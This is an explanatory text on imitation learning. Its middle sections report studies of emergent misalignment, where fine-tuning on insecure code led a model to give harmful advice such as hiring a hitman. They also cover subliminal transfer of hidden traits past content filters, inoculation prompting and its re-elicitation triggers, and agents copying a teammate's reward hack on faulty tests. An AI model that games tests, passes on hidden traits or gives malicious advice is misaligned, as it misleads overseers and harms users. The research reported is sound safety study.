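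DART, a method that Laskey and others introduced in 2017, disturbs the demonstrator's actions during recording with noise shaped to resemble the errors of the policy in training. Zhang and colleagues show that simpler noise, the same in every direction, can also work, and that designers can collect all the demonstrations before they train anything. Their proof assumes that the machine and the demonstrator both respond smoothly to small changes, and that the demonstrator can recover from them. Some demonstrations must also be recorded without noise, because a learner trained only on noisy ones can drift from the normal path by an amount that depends on the size of the noise.

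In a simulation of a two-legged running machine, plain noise did about as well as the more elaborate methods. On a simulated humanoid, plain noise was more reliable than DAgger and DART. The humanoid's early policies were poor, which hurt methods that depend on the policy's behavior, and DART's shaped noise could be too strong.

Chunking may work in practice mainly for reasons other than stability. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) propose that it helps because human demonstrators remember what they have just done, while most robot policies see only the last one or two camera images. Such a policy can't tell whether a demonstrator's pause has just begun or is about to end, but carrying out a longer chunk gets it past the pause.

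One experiment used a simulated task in which a robot screws a leg into a table top. One set of demonstrations came from a script that used no more of the past than the policy could see. Another came from the same script with hidden plans, pauses and repeated attempts at alignment added. Policies trained on the first set did best when they took a new observation after every action, while policies trained on the second set, or on human demonstrations, did best when they carried out longer chunks of actions between observations. With only 100 demonstrations, even policies trained on the first set did best with chunks of four actions, as one would expect if chunking helped by reducing compounding error. With 200 or more demonstrations, that advantage disappeared. Three rounds of a DAgger variant hardly changed the best chunk length.

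This is evidence about why chunking helps when designers have a reasonable amount of data, and it does not affect the theorem. Zeng and colleagues made the direct comparison with compounding error on only one simulated task, but they found the effect of the demonstrators' memory on all four tasks where they looked for it.

### Causal confusion

A policy can also go wrong by basing its actions on the wrong feature of the situation. Suppose each driver coasts for the first 60 steps of the approach to the stop sign and brakes for the last 40, and the car's data include its own previous action. A policy that simply repeats the previous action matches the drivers' actions at 99 steps out of 100, missing only the step where braking begins. On the road, however, the previous action is the policy's own. It starts by coasting, so it keeps coasting through the stop sign. It is then wrong at 40 steps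 out of 100, compared with 1 in 100 on the recordings.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) named this problem in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*. The learner picks up a cue that accompanies the right action without being a reason for it. Their illustration is a car whose camera can see a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The cloned policy learns to brake when the light is on, and so has no reason to brake for a pedestrian. A policy trained on the same images with the dashboard covered up has to use the pedestrian, and it drives well. Ordinary training can't separate the two cues, because in the recordings they predict braking equally well. They come apart only when something other than the demonstrator controls the brake.

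To test the idea, de Haan and colleagues trained pairs of identical networks on the same demonstrations for five standard tasks, including the video game Pong. One network in each pair also received the previous action, which in the video games appeared as a small symbol on the screen. All the networks predicted held-out demonstrations almost perfectly. But when acting, the networks given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, the network given the previous action predicted the expert better but played worse.

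The same pattern appeared in an earlier experiment by Wang and others, who used behavioral cloning to train two driving policies in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Only one policy received a record of the car's recent positions.

| Measure | With recent positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out driving (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.9 | 269.0 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
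| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The number of collisions varied a great deal for both policies, but all three driving measures favour the policy that was worse at prediction.

De Haan and colleagues propose solving this by experiment. They train one network that can act on any subset of its inputs, try different subsets, and keep the one that earns the highest score. On two simple control tasks, a few tens of trial runs were enough to identify the misleading input. Asking an expert about the states where different subsets led to different actions also worked on those two tasks, with far fewer questions than DAgger needed, but it failed on the video games.

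A misleading cue can come from the learner's surroundings as well as from its own actions. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot that learns to make coffee from demonstrations in which the cup always stands next to a bowl. The robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl, and it will succeed until somebody moves the bowl.

More recent results suggest that giving a policy its history is less risky than it used to be. Zeng and colleagues did not test for causal confusion, but they varied how many past images their policies received. When a real robot had to tip a single pill out of a bottle, its best success rate was 75 per cent with 2 images, 90 per cent with 8 and 75 per cent with 12. They ran only 20 trials of each version, so these differences could be partly luck, but a moderate amount of history also helped on their other tasks. Larger datasets extended the range of history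 lengths that helped. For two of the simulated tasks and both real ones, they also used a network design meant to keep the policy from relying on the latest images alone. Extra information can still hurt, but how much depends on the amount of data and the design of the network.

### Errors that no demonstrator made

The mistakes in this section differ in origin from those of the admissions program or the chess models, because no demonstrator made them. All the drivers in the last example braked for the stop sign, but the car trained on them never did. Mario's expert never stood pressed against an obstacle. In the table-leg task, the demonstrators paused and realigned the leg a few times before going on, but some of the policies trained on them kept realigning it until time ran out, even though each movement was a reasonably accurate copy of something in the demonstrations.

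The two kinds of error need different remedies. More recordings of the same drivers can make the car steadier, but it will still roll through stop signs 70 per cent of the time. DAgger would not change that either if its expert also rolled through stop signs. Replacing the 70 drivers who rolled with 70 who stopped would remove the copied violation, but it would not help a car that gets lost as soon as it brakes late.

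To classify an error, an investigator can ask what the demonstrators did, or would have done, in the same state. If they would have acted as the car did, the error was copied; otherwise, it arose in the learning. Some accidents involve both kinds of error. Suppose the drivers who rolled through the stop crossed the stop line at 8 km/h, and the car brakes late and crosses it at 25 km/h. The car copied its failure to stop from the drivers, but the extra 17 km/h arose in the learning, which affects how much of the blame, if any, could be theirs.

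Tests on held-out recordings reveal errors that arise during learning as poorly as they reveal copied ones, because the recordings contain few of the states where errors from learning happen. To find these errors, a designer has to let the policy act, in a simulator or under supervision, and observe which states it reaches.

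## How flawed examples change behaviour outside the task

A car that copies rolling stops, or drifts off course after braking late, makes those mistakes only while driving. A fault in a language model can spread much further because the same network answers questions on many subjects. Fine-tuning the network on examples of one narrow fault changes its parameters, which may also alter its answers to unrelated questions.

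### Insecure code and harmful advice

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) call this effect *emergent misalignment* in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They first described it in a preprint in February 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant replies with code that contains a security hole, without any warning or explanation.

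As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code in more than 80 per cent of new programming tasks. It also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It suggested that a bored user look for expired medicines to take, and that a user fed up with their husband consider hiring a hitman. The researchers repeatedly asked the model eight such open questions and had GPT-4o grade the answers. About 20 per cent were *misaligned* (roughly, harmful or malicious), compared with none from the original model. For a fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50 per cent.

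These rates overstate how often the model misbehaves in general. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the eight questions were picked afterwards because the answers were interesting, and that the rate on 48 preregistered questions was 6 per cent. But even 6 per cent is a lot for a model whose training examples contained only code. The result surprised researchers, which bears on whether a designer could have foreseen it before 2025.

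### The same code, requested for a class

Betley and colleagues also trained models on several comparison datasets. Models trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned, and neither did models trained to comply with harmful requests. In the most informative comparison, the assistant gave the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class about security. Those models did not become broadly misaligned either.

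In behaviour cloning, the user's request is part of the state. A malicious or careless programmer would write insecure code in reply to an ordinary request, but a helpful one would write it for a teacher who needs examples of security holes. Training makes the code more probable in both cases, but only in the first does it also make other behaviour associated with malice more probable. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the effect depends on the assistant's "perceived intent" in the examples as well as on their content. On this account, the intent that matters is the one the examples suggest, which may differ from the demonstrator's actual intent.

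In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues later retested models trained on insecure code that users had asked for, but worded the questions like the training examples, with a remark about preparing materials for a class. GPT-4.1 then gave misaligned answers 7.1 per cent of the time, while versions trained on secure code stayed near zero. GPT-4o's rate hardly changed, at 0.3 per cent. An innocent reason for the request can therefore limit the effect to similar requests without removing it.

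Training data may not need to be malicious to cause misalignment outside the task. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) describes models trained on harmless but unusual tastes. After training on aesthetic preferences, 5.88 per cent of a model's coherent answers were misaligned, compared with 4.52 per cent after training on scatological ones. Apparent intent could still explain why some malicious datasets produce much higher rates.

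Language models wrote most of these datasets, which makes it hard to draw conclusions about ordinary human mistakes. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, also trained models on data written by people. These models became broadly misaligned only if they also became slightly incoherent or were slightly misaligned to begin with. There is little evidence so far that training on the bugs of well-meaning programmers makes a model malicious.

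### How many bad examples it takes

Wang and colleagues kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied the share that was bad. Misalignment appeared when 25 per cent of the health advice was subtly wrong, but for code it appeared only at 75 per cent. Subtly wrong advice produced slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, and it is also harder to spot.

They also found that the damage was easy to undo. Further training on 120 examples of secure code reduced the rate in a misaligned GPT-4o to 0.1 per cent. Training on 120 examples of correct health advice instead reduced it to 0.5 per cent, even though the original fault was in code.

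Misaligned answers can be rare on ordinary questions but much more common when a prompt resembles the flawed training examples. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On ordinary questions, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4 per cent even when insecure code made up 90 per cent of the training examples. When the researchers asked for answers formatted as a Python string, which resembles the training examples, the rate was 22.3 per cent for a model trained on only 20 per cent insecure code. Some misalignment remained with 5 per cent insecure code.

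Another of their datasets consisted of recipes, 20 per cent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The trained model's answers to "Hey I feel bored" were all harmless, but 8.7 per cent were misaligned when the user said they were bored on a fishing trip. The model had learned to behave differently in situations that differed in the data, as the car in the earlier example did when its sensors could detect a police car.

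Later training on good examples did not fully remove the misalignment. After 10,000 of them, GPT-4o's misalignment on ordinary questions was close to zero. With the Python format it was 0.41 per cent, still low but about ten times higher. A designer who tests only ordinary questions could wrongly conclude that a model is sound.

### Villains, eroded safety training and overtraining

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside the network using a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks internal activity into separate features. They compared GPT-4o before and after training on bad examples and looked for features that had become more active. The feature that most strongly influenced misalignment usually responds to toxic speech by morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Artificially increasing its activity made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and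 reducing it in misaligned models made them behave better.

Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns to imitate many characters, including villains, from its initial training text. Villains are more likely than helpful assistants to give bad advice, so when the model is later trained on bad advice, strengthening the villain character is one way to lower the training loss. Villains in the text also lie, threaten and break the law, so the model may start to do the same. The model's internal feature for this character became more active when only 5 per cent of the data was bad, before the researchers' tests detected any misalignment, so it could serve as an early warning.

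In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent. They searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. If they are right, storytellers who did nothing wrong contribute to a harmful answer, along with whoever supplied the bad examples.

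*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes a competing explanation, that narrow training wears away a model's earlier safety training. This cannot be the only cause, because Betley and colleagues found the effect in a model that had never had such training, although they had to embed their questions in a programming task to get answers other than code. Wang and colleagues also found it in a version of GPT-4o without safety training. However, Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that were better aligned at the start deteriorated more, as the erosion theory would predict, so both processes may contribute.

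Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 open models they tested showed it in both training runs. Both had more than 200 billion parameters. They compared models trained on insecure code with models trained on secure code, because any fine-tuning can make a model somewhat worse.

Schreiber and Goldstein attribute the misalignment to training for too long. In the runs where it appeared, the models had learned an average of 93 per cent of the coding task before it became detectable, so stopping early could prevent most of the harm with little loss of task skill. Betley and colleagues had doubted that stopping early would work, based on one 32-billion-parameter model. Schreiber and Goldstein's evidence covers more models, but in one run stopping in time meant giving up a quarter of the task skill.

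The overall misalignment rate also combines different problems. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight open models on 13 datasets. Deception increased in every model, even one with little misalignment overall. Coherence also fell in every model, so some of the bad answers may reflect lost ability.

### Subliminal learning

A person who inspects the examples that cause emergent misalignment can find the bad code or advice. In *subliminal learning*, first reported by Cloud and others in 2025, the examples look harmless. Developers often train one model, the *student*, to imitate the outputs of another, the *teacher*. Cloud and others found that the student can also pick up traits of the teacher that seem unrelated to those outputs.

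Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the basic experiment:

1. Instruct the teacher that it loves cats, then ask it to continue sequences of random numbers.
2. Discard any output that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. Train the student, a copy of the same original model, on the remaining sequences without the instruction about cats.
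4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student often names cats. Cloud and others found that misalignment could pass between models in the same way, and that code and written reasoning, like numbers, could carry a trait.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the effect with an open model called Qwen and extended it to politicians. A student trained on numbers from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78 per cent of its answers, compared with 0.06 per cent for a student trained on neutral numbers. They also trained a classifier to tell a biased teacher's sequences from neutral ones. It scored 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A content filter would therefore have had almost nothing to detect.

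*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains how numbers can carry a preference. Instructing a teacher model to love cats shifts its internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it produces. A student that starts as a copy of the teacher can match those numbers by learning the same shift, which also makes it more likely to favour cats. Removing the shift from the teacher stopped its numbers from passing on the preference, and reversing it in the trained student removed more than half of the effect. Traits that such a shift could not produce in the original model generally did not pass to the student.

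The explanation also predicts a weaker effect between different models, because the same shift may affect their numbers differently. In an example from *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student became better at counting letters after training on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated questions. A student built on a different model scored 9.5 per cent, practically the same as its control's 9.3 per cent.

However, a shared starting point is not strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained thousands of small students and counted how many were more likely to name the teacher's animal than any control student. The last column gives the median increase among those students.

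| Teacher and student | Share of runs above every control | Median increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model (Pythia) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different model families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

The effect also depends on how the student is trained and tested. Nief and colleagues found it when they used *LoRA*, a method that trains a small add-on to the network, but it disappeared when they trained all the parameters. Tang, Anand and Paulo observed it when training all the parameters of a different and much smaller model, so LoRA can't be essential in general. Nief and colleagues also found that the instructions at the start of a conversation usually had to match those used in training. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers with matching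 instructions, but in 12.9 per cent with no instructions, not far above the original 8.9 per cent.

The effect varies with the model and the trait. Van der Weijden and colleagues found it weaker in a Gemma model and almost absent in a Ministral one. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found it in eight new tasks, even after filtering by fixed rules and by GPT-4.1. But when the task was summarising text, a preference for whales transferred almost completely, while one for giraffes did not transfer at all.

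In all these experiments the demonstrator was a model, usually the same one as the learner. A human driver or programmer shares no network parameters with the learner, so the results give little reason to expect people to pass on hidden traits this way. The findings matter most when a company trains its next model on the outputs of an earlier one.

### Asking for the fault during training

*Inoculation prompting* is a remedy for designers who know what is wrong with the examples but want to use them anyway. Two papers titled *Inoculation Prompting*, one by Tan and others and one by Wichers and others, described it in October 2025. The designer adds an instruction to the training examples that asks for the fault, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and leaves it out when people use the model.

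The cloning loss roughly explains why this works. It is largest for replies to which the model assigns low probability, so training on insecure code after an ordinary request produces a large parameter update. The added instruction makes the same code likely from the start, so the update is much smaller. Whatever the model does learn is also tied to a state that includes the instruction. The comparison with insecure code requested for a class works similarly, except that the reasons given there varied from one example to the next.

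According to Schreiber and Goldstein, Tan and others reduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20 per cent to about 3 per cent. Wichers and others tested whether the method could separate a wanted trait from an unwanted one. They trained a model to favour answers that were both playful and brief, and added an instruction to be brief. When the instruction was removed after training, the model was almost as playful as one trained normally but had picked up almost none of the brevity. Dubiński and colleagues report that Anthropic has also used the method in training its production models, with a substantial reduction in misalignment.

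The fault can return when a later prompt resembles the training instruction. Tan and others found that telling the model "You are evil" was enough to bring it back, and "You write insecure code" also did so to some extent. Dubiński and colleagues used prompts as harmless as "You are a direct, honest assistant" to get misaligned answers from models inoculated against insecure code. Neither the original model nor one trained on secure code did this.

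In another test, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on harmless personal facts that together matched Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler in 31 per cent of its answers when the question used the same format as the training examples. With inoculation, seven of ten models did so in at most 1 per cent. However, when the researchers repeated the training instruction after training, the rate rose to nearly 100 per cent. Instructions with the opposite meaning sometimes triggered the behaviour too. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the strongest triggers produce internal activity similar to that produced by the training instruction, and that this similarity predicts which instructions will trigger the behaviour better than similar wording does.

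Training a model on its own outputs weakens these triggers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions with obvious lies, and included an instruction to do so in the training prompts. When another model had written the lies, repeating the instruction after training made 21.6 per cent of answers to other questions misaligned. When GPT-4.1 had written them itself, the figure was 11.6 per cent, and similar or opposite instructions no longer had any effect. Inoculation therefore lowers the risk in ordinary use, but a designer still has to test the model with prompts that resemble the training data.

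### Copying without training

A model can also copy a fault from an example it reads while working, without any training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, and told them not to cheat. Of agents working alone, 7 per cent cheated. When a shared record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent of the agents that saw it also cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Susceptibility varied between models, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an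 accepted cheat. Imitation learning changes a policy's parameters, so the copied habit remains after the examples are gone. Vaid's agents had fixed parameters, and only the state changed to include the teammate's work. Within the same conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 per cent. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming tasks, and it is still unknown whether such cheats would cause lasting misalignment if they entered a training set.

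## How averaging and selection remove mistakes, and which ones stay

A learner can make fewer mistakes than the people it imitates, because the demonstrators' mistakes sometimes cancel out when one policy learns from all of them, or because the designer gives the better recordings more weight. Both can be very effective against slips, but a fault that most demonstrators share usually remains, and can become more frequent, unless somebody checks the recordings against a standard that did not come from the demonstrators.

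### Majority votes

Suppose three drivers each choose wrongly at a crossing 30 per cent of the time, independently, and a car copies the majority. All three are wrong with probability 0.3³ = 0.027, and exactly two are wrong with probability 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 = 0.189, so the car is wrong 21.6 per cent of the time. With 11 drivers the error rate is 7.8 per cent, and it keeps falling towards zero as more drivers are added.

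Majority voting makes errors more frequent when each driver is usually wrong. If each driver errs 70 per cent of the time, a majority vote of three is wrong 78.4 per cent of the time, and a vote of 11 is wrong 92.2 per cent.

A cloned policy does not poll anybody, but its probabilities already approximate the share of demonstrators who took each action. A designer can turn those shares into a vote by lowering the *temperature*, τ, a setting that adjusts the probabilities before the policy picks an action:

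$$\pi_\tau(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b \pi(b \mid s)^{1/\tau}}$$

A temperature of 1 changes nothing, so the policy trained on the 100 drivers rolls through the stop sign 70 per cent of the time. That rises to 84.5 per cent at a temperature of 0.5 and 99.98 per cent at 0.1. With such *low-temperature output*, the policy almost always takes its most probable action.

A low-temperature policy copies the majority action in each situation that its data distinguish. In the earlier example, 20 per cent of drivers rolled when a police car was at the corner and 82.5 per cent when it wasn't. If the data included the police car, the policy would always stop when it was there and always roll otherwise.

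Suppose 10 per cent of drivers roll through the stop sign at ordinary crossings because of slips, and 80 per cent do so at the one crossing where a hedge hides the sign. A car that learns from these drivers and chooses its actions at low temperature favours whatever most of them did. If the data distinguish the hedge crossing from the others, the car stops at all the ordinary crossings and drives past the hidden sign every time. If the data lump all the crossings together, the drivers who rolled past the hedge are outnumbered by those who stopped elsewhere, and the car stops at the hidden sign too.

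Averaging continuous actions also reduces random errors but leaves shared ones. Suppose drivers start braking *b* metres too late on average, with a standard deviation of σ metres. The average braking point of *n* independent drivers then has an expected squared error of *b*² + σ²/*n*. With *b* = 3, σ = 4 and *n* = 100, the random part of the error shrinks from 4 metres to 0.4, but a car that copies the average still brakes about 3 metres late.

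### Chess models that outplay their demonstrators

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, asked when an imitator can outperform every one of its demonstrators. An exact copy of their average cannot. If *k* demonstrators contribute equally in every state, the copy acts like each of them with probability 1/*k*, so its expected reward *R* is the average of theirs:

$$R(\bar\pi) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(\pi_i) \le \max_i R(\pi_i)$$

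Low-temperature output can get past this limit, because the most common action may be better than what any one demonstrator does on average. Zhang and colleagues prove that it does so when a single demonstrator knows the best action but sometimes acts at random, and when each demonstrator is an expert in some situations and acts at random in the rest.

The researchers tested the idea by training networks on Lichess games from 2023. The networks learned to continue a written list of moves, with no board or rules provided. Each network trained only on games by players rated below a cutoff of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The researchers rated each network by having it play 300 games against three levels of Stockfish, and counted a game as lost if the network failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

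The networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500 at a temperature of 0.001. They surpassed their demonstrators only at low temperatures. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass its demonstrators at any temperature.

The improvement came from a small share of positions. For the 1000-level network, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6 to 29.6 per cent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that weak players often play reasonably until they blunder at a key moment. If different players blunder in different ways, the good move remains the most common.

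They attribute the 1500-level network's failure to a lack of diversity. On their account, a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random errors, but a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player who makes random errors. They found that players' moves in common positions varied less in the 1300 data than in the 1000 data, and less still in the 1500 data. This fits the explanation, but they compared only three datasets, and the measure leaves out most of the middle of the game, where almost every position is unique.

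Some chess mistakes are common to many players, however, as McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's blunder predictor indicated. If most players choose the same bad move in a position, a vote will choose it too. Zhang and colleagues describe the effect as removing errors, and say it is not evidence that a model can find solutions that human experts cannot.

### Specialists and shared misconceptions

People who know little about a subject often share misconceptions, so their errors are not independent and a majority vote may not remove them. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes three ways a model can outperform its sources. In *skill denoising*, the model takes the majority vote of its sources. In *skill selection*, it learns each subject mainly from the people who know it. In *skill generalization*, it combines what different people know to answer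 a question that none of them could.

They tested all three with simulated experts. They built a network of facts about fictional people and places, gave each expert a partly false version of it, and trained language models on paragraphs generated from the experts' beliefs. In the denoising experiment, each expert was right about only 20 per cent of the facts. A model trained on 100 such experts answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly at low temperature, but at a temperature of 1 it was about as accurate as the experts.

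A vote can succeed with such poor voters because the right answer only has to be the most common one. If 20 per cent of experts name the right birthplace and the other 80 per cent spread their answers over dozens of towns, the right one wins. At the stop sign there are only two actions, so the drivers who err all choose the same wrong one.

Skill selection depends on who supplies the data in each state. Suppose one courier never errs on the north side of a city but errs 40 per cent of the time on the south side, and another has the opposite record. If they drove equally often on both sides, each would err 20 per cent of the time. If each courier supplies 90 per cent of the recordings from the side they know, an exact copy errs only 4 per cent of the time on either side. The copy therefore errs less often than either courier, without any change of temperature. Zhang and colleagues' proof does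 not rule this out, because it covers only demonstrators who contribute equally in every state. In the same way, local drivers who know about the sign behind the hedge could outweigh the visitors who miss it, provided that the locals supply most of the recordings there.

In Abreu and colleagues' experiment, each expert knew only 1 or 10 per cent of the facts, concentrated in certain topics. With enough experts, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect if the experts wrote mostly about what they knew. Accuracy fell as they wrote more about other subjects.

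Skill generalization was harder. Some questions required linking a fact that one expert knew with a fact that another knew. A model answered 34 per cent of these correctly, compared with 20 per cent for a simple guessing rule. When it wrote down the intermediate fact first, its accuracy rose to over 60 per cent.

All the experts in these experiments were simulated, and the researchers chose the rules their errors followed. The experiments show that these effects are possible, but not how often real demonstrators' errors are independent enough for them to occur.

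### Scoring the recordings

A designer who suspects that some recordings are better than others can make them count for more. Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, propose a method that needs scores for only part of the data:

1. Somebody gives a sample of the recorded actions a *confidence score* between 0 and 1, the probability that an ideal demonstrator produced the action.
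2. A classifier learns from this sample, with help from the unscored data, to score the remaining actions.
3. The designer multiplies each action's weight by its score *r* and divides by the average score α.
4. The learner imitates the weighted data.

The third step follows from Bayes' rule. If *p*(*x*) is how often a state-action pair *x* occurs in the mixed data, then *r*(*x*)*p*(*x*)/α is how often it would occur if every demonstrator were ideal. For the fourth step, Wu and colleagues used *adversarial imitation*, which trains a second network to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the recordings and trains the learner until the second network can no longer do so. In behaviour cloning, a designer can multiply each action's loss by the same weights.

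Wu and colleagues argue that scoring is usually easier than demonstrating. Many basketball fans, for example, can recognise a good move they could never make. In their tests on simulated robots, a third of the data came from a well-trained policy and the rest from two half-trained ones. With scores for only 20 per cent of the data, this method and a variant without the separate classifier outperformed unweighted imitation by a wide margin. The variant came close to the best policy on four tasks.

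In these tests, a classifier trained on the demonstrations produced the scores instead of people. On one task, Wu and colleagues added random noise to the scores, and both methods still performed well. Random noise represents a scorer who makes slips, but they did not test a scorer with a consistent bias.

Such a bias would change what a cloner learns from the 100 drivers. A scorer who goes by the traffic code might give each full stop 0.9 and each roll 0.1. The 30 stops then have a total weight of 27 and the 70 rolls a total weight of 7, so a cloner trained on them rolls 7/34, or 21 per cent, of the time. At low temperature it always stops. Another scorer, who values a smooth ride, might give each roll 0.8 and each stop 0.5. The rolls then total 56 and the stops 15, so the cloner rolls 79 per cent of the time, more often than the drivers did. Whoever chooses the scorer therefore decides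 whether the company's car usually stops or usually rolls.

Weighting also leaves less data to learn from. A standard formula for the effective number of recordings is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. With the first scorer's weights, the 100 recordings count as 34²/25, or about 46.

*Behavioural cloning from noisy demonstrations* (2021) uses the policy's own probabilities as weights instead of a scorer, on the assumption that good actions are the common ones. According to *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2023), these weights tend to shift towards poor demonstrations when most demonstrations are poor. In a simplified version for the stop sign, the first policy would give rolling a weight of 0.7 and stopping a weight of 0.3. The next policy would roll 84.5 per cent of the time and the one after that 92.7 per cent,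 so repeated weighting moves the policy towards always choosing the most common action.

### Estimating each demonstrator's skill

Crowd-sourced data often record who supplied each demonstration, even if nobody has judged its quality. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, use this information in a method called ILEED. It assumes that there is one ideal policy π*, and that demonstrator *i* follows it in state *s* with probability ρ<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*) and otherwise picks one of the |*A*| available actions at random:

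$$\pi_i(a \mid s) = \rho_i(s)\,\pi^*(a \mid s) + \frac{1 - \rho_i(s)}{|A|}$$

The skill ρ<sub>*i*</sub> runs from 0 for a demonstrator who acts completely at random to 1 for an expert. Training starts with guesses at the ideal policy and each demonstrator's skill, then adjusts both to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. A demonstrator whose actions fit the current ideal policy gets a higher skill estimate, and therefore more influence on the next version of that policy. If the designer fixes every skill at 1, the method reduces to ordinary behaviour cloning.

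Skilled people tend to make similar choices, while random errors follow no pattern, so even a few good demonstrators can stand out. In a small grid game with obstacles, one of ten simulated demonstrators was competent and the other nine acted almost at random. ILEED earned an average reward of 0.91 out of a maximum of 1, and plain cloning earned 0.18. Random errors explain only part of cloning's poor result, because it earned just 0.63 when all ten demonstrators were competent.

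ILEED can also combine specialists. Beliaev and colleagues put three small tasks in a row and used three demonstrators, each an expert in one task and almost always random in the other two. The best demonstrator earned 0.44, and the learned policy earned 0.70. When all three demonstrators were perfect at every task, the policy did slightly worse than they did, earning 0.89 compared with their 0.94.

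With human data, the gains were smaller. Six people of varying ability operated a robot arm that had to put a square nut on a rod. The researchers compared ILEED with a form of behaviour cloning that remembers recent steps:

| Demonstrations used | Cloning, success rate | ILEED, success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 from the two worst operators | 39.3% | 46.7% |
| 100 from the two middling operators | 45.3% | 53.3% |
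| 100 from the two best operators | 66.0% | 72.7% |
| All 300 | 78.0% | 78.0% |

Both methods did best with all the data. Keeping only the best operators' demonstrations would have lowered performance by 12 percentage points with cloning and about 5 with ILEED. The weaker operators' mistakes did less harm than losing their 200 demonstrations would have, presumably because those demonstrations contained plenty of good actions and covered more situations. On the full dataset, estimating skill brought no improvement.

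ILEED's main weakness is that it assumes faults are random. Suppose the 100 drivers pass the stop sign many times, and 70 always roll through while 30 always stop. If the ideal policy is to roll, the method can give the 70 a skill of 1, so their recordings add nothing to the loss. It has to model the other 30 as acting at random, so each of their recordings adds ln 2, or 0.69, and the average loss is 0.21. If the ideal policy is to stop, it has to model the 70 as random instead, and the average loss is 0.49. Rolling has the lower loss, so training chooses it and gives the 30 law-abiding drivers a skill of zero.

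Beliaev and colleagues acknowledge that their model of faults is simple and suggest that richer models could capture other kinds of faults. But even a richer model could not favor the 30 drivers over the 70 without information that the recordings don't contain.

### Removing the slip and keeping the recovery

Whether the operator is good or poor, a demonstration can contain both a brief mistake and an excellent recovery. Deleting every demonstration that contains a mistake would also delete the recoveries, which a cloned policy needs when it goes off course.

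Qin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Monotonic Progress*, use the recoveries to locate the mistakes. When a robot operator drops a block and reaches for it again, something must have gone wrong just before. Their method, ReTVL, has four steps:

1. In 30 recordings per task, a person marks the moments when the operator starts to correct a mistake.
2. A network learns to estimate from camera images how far the task has progressed. The estimate should normally rise with time, but around each mark the training pushes it to dip and then recover.
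3. The network scores a larger set of recordings. Each short chunk of actions gets a weight between 0 and 1, depending on how much the estimated progress rises while the robot carries it out.
4. A policy clones the weighted chunks.
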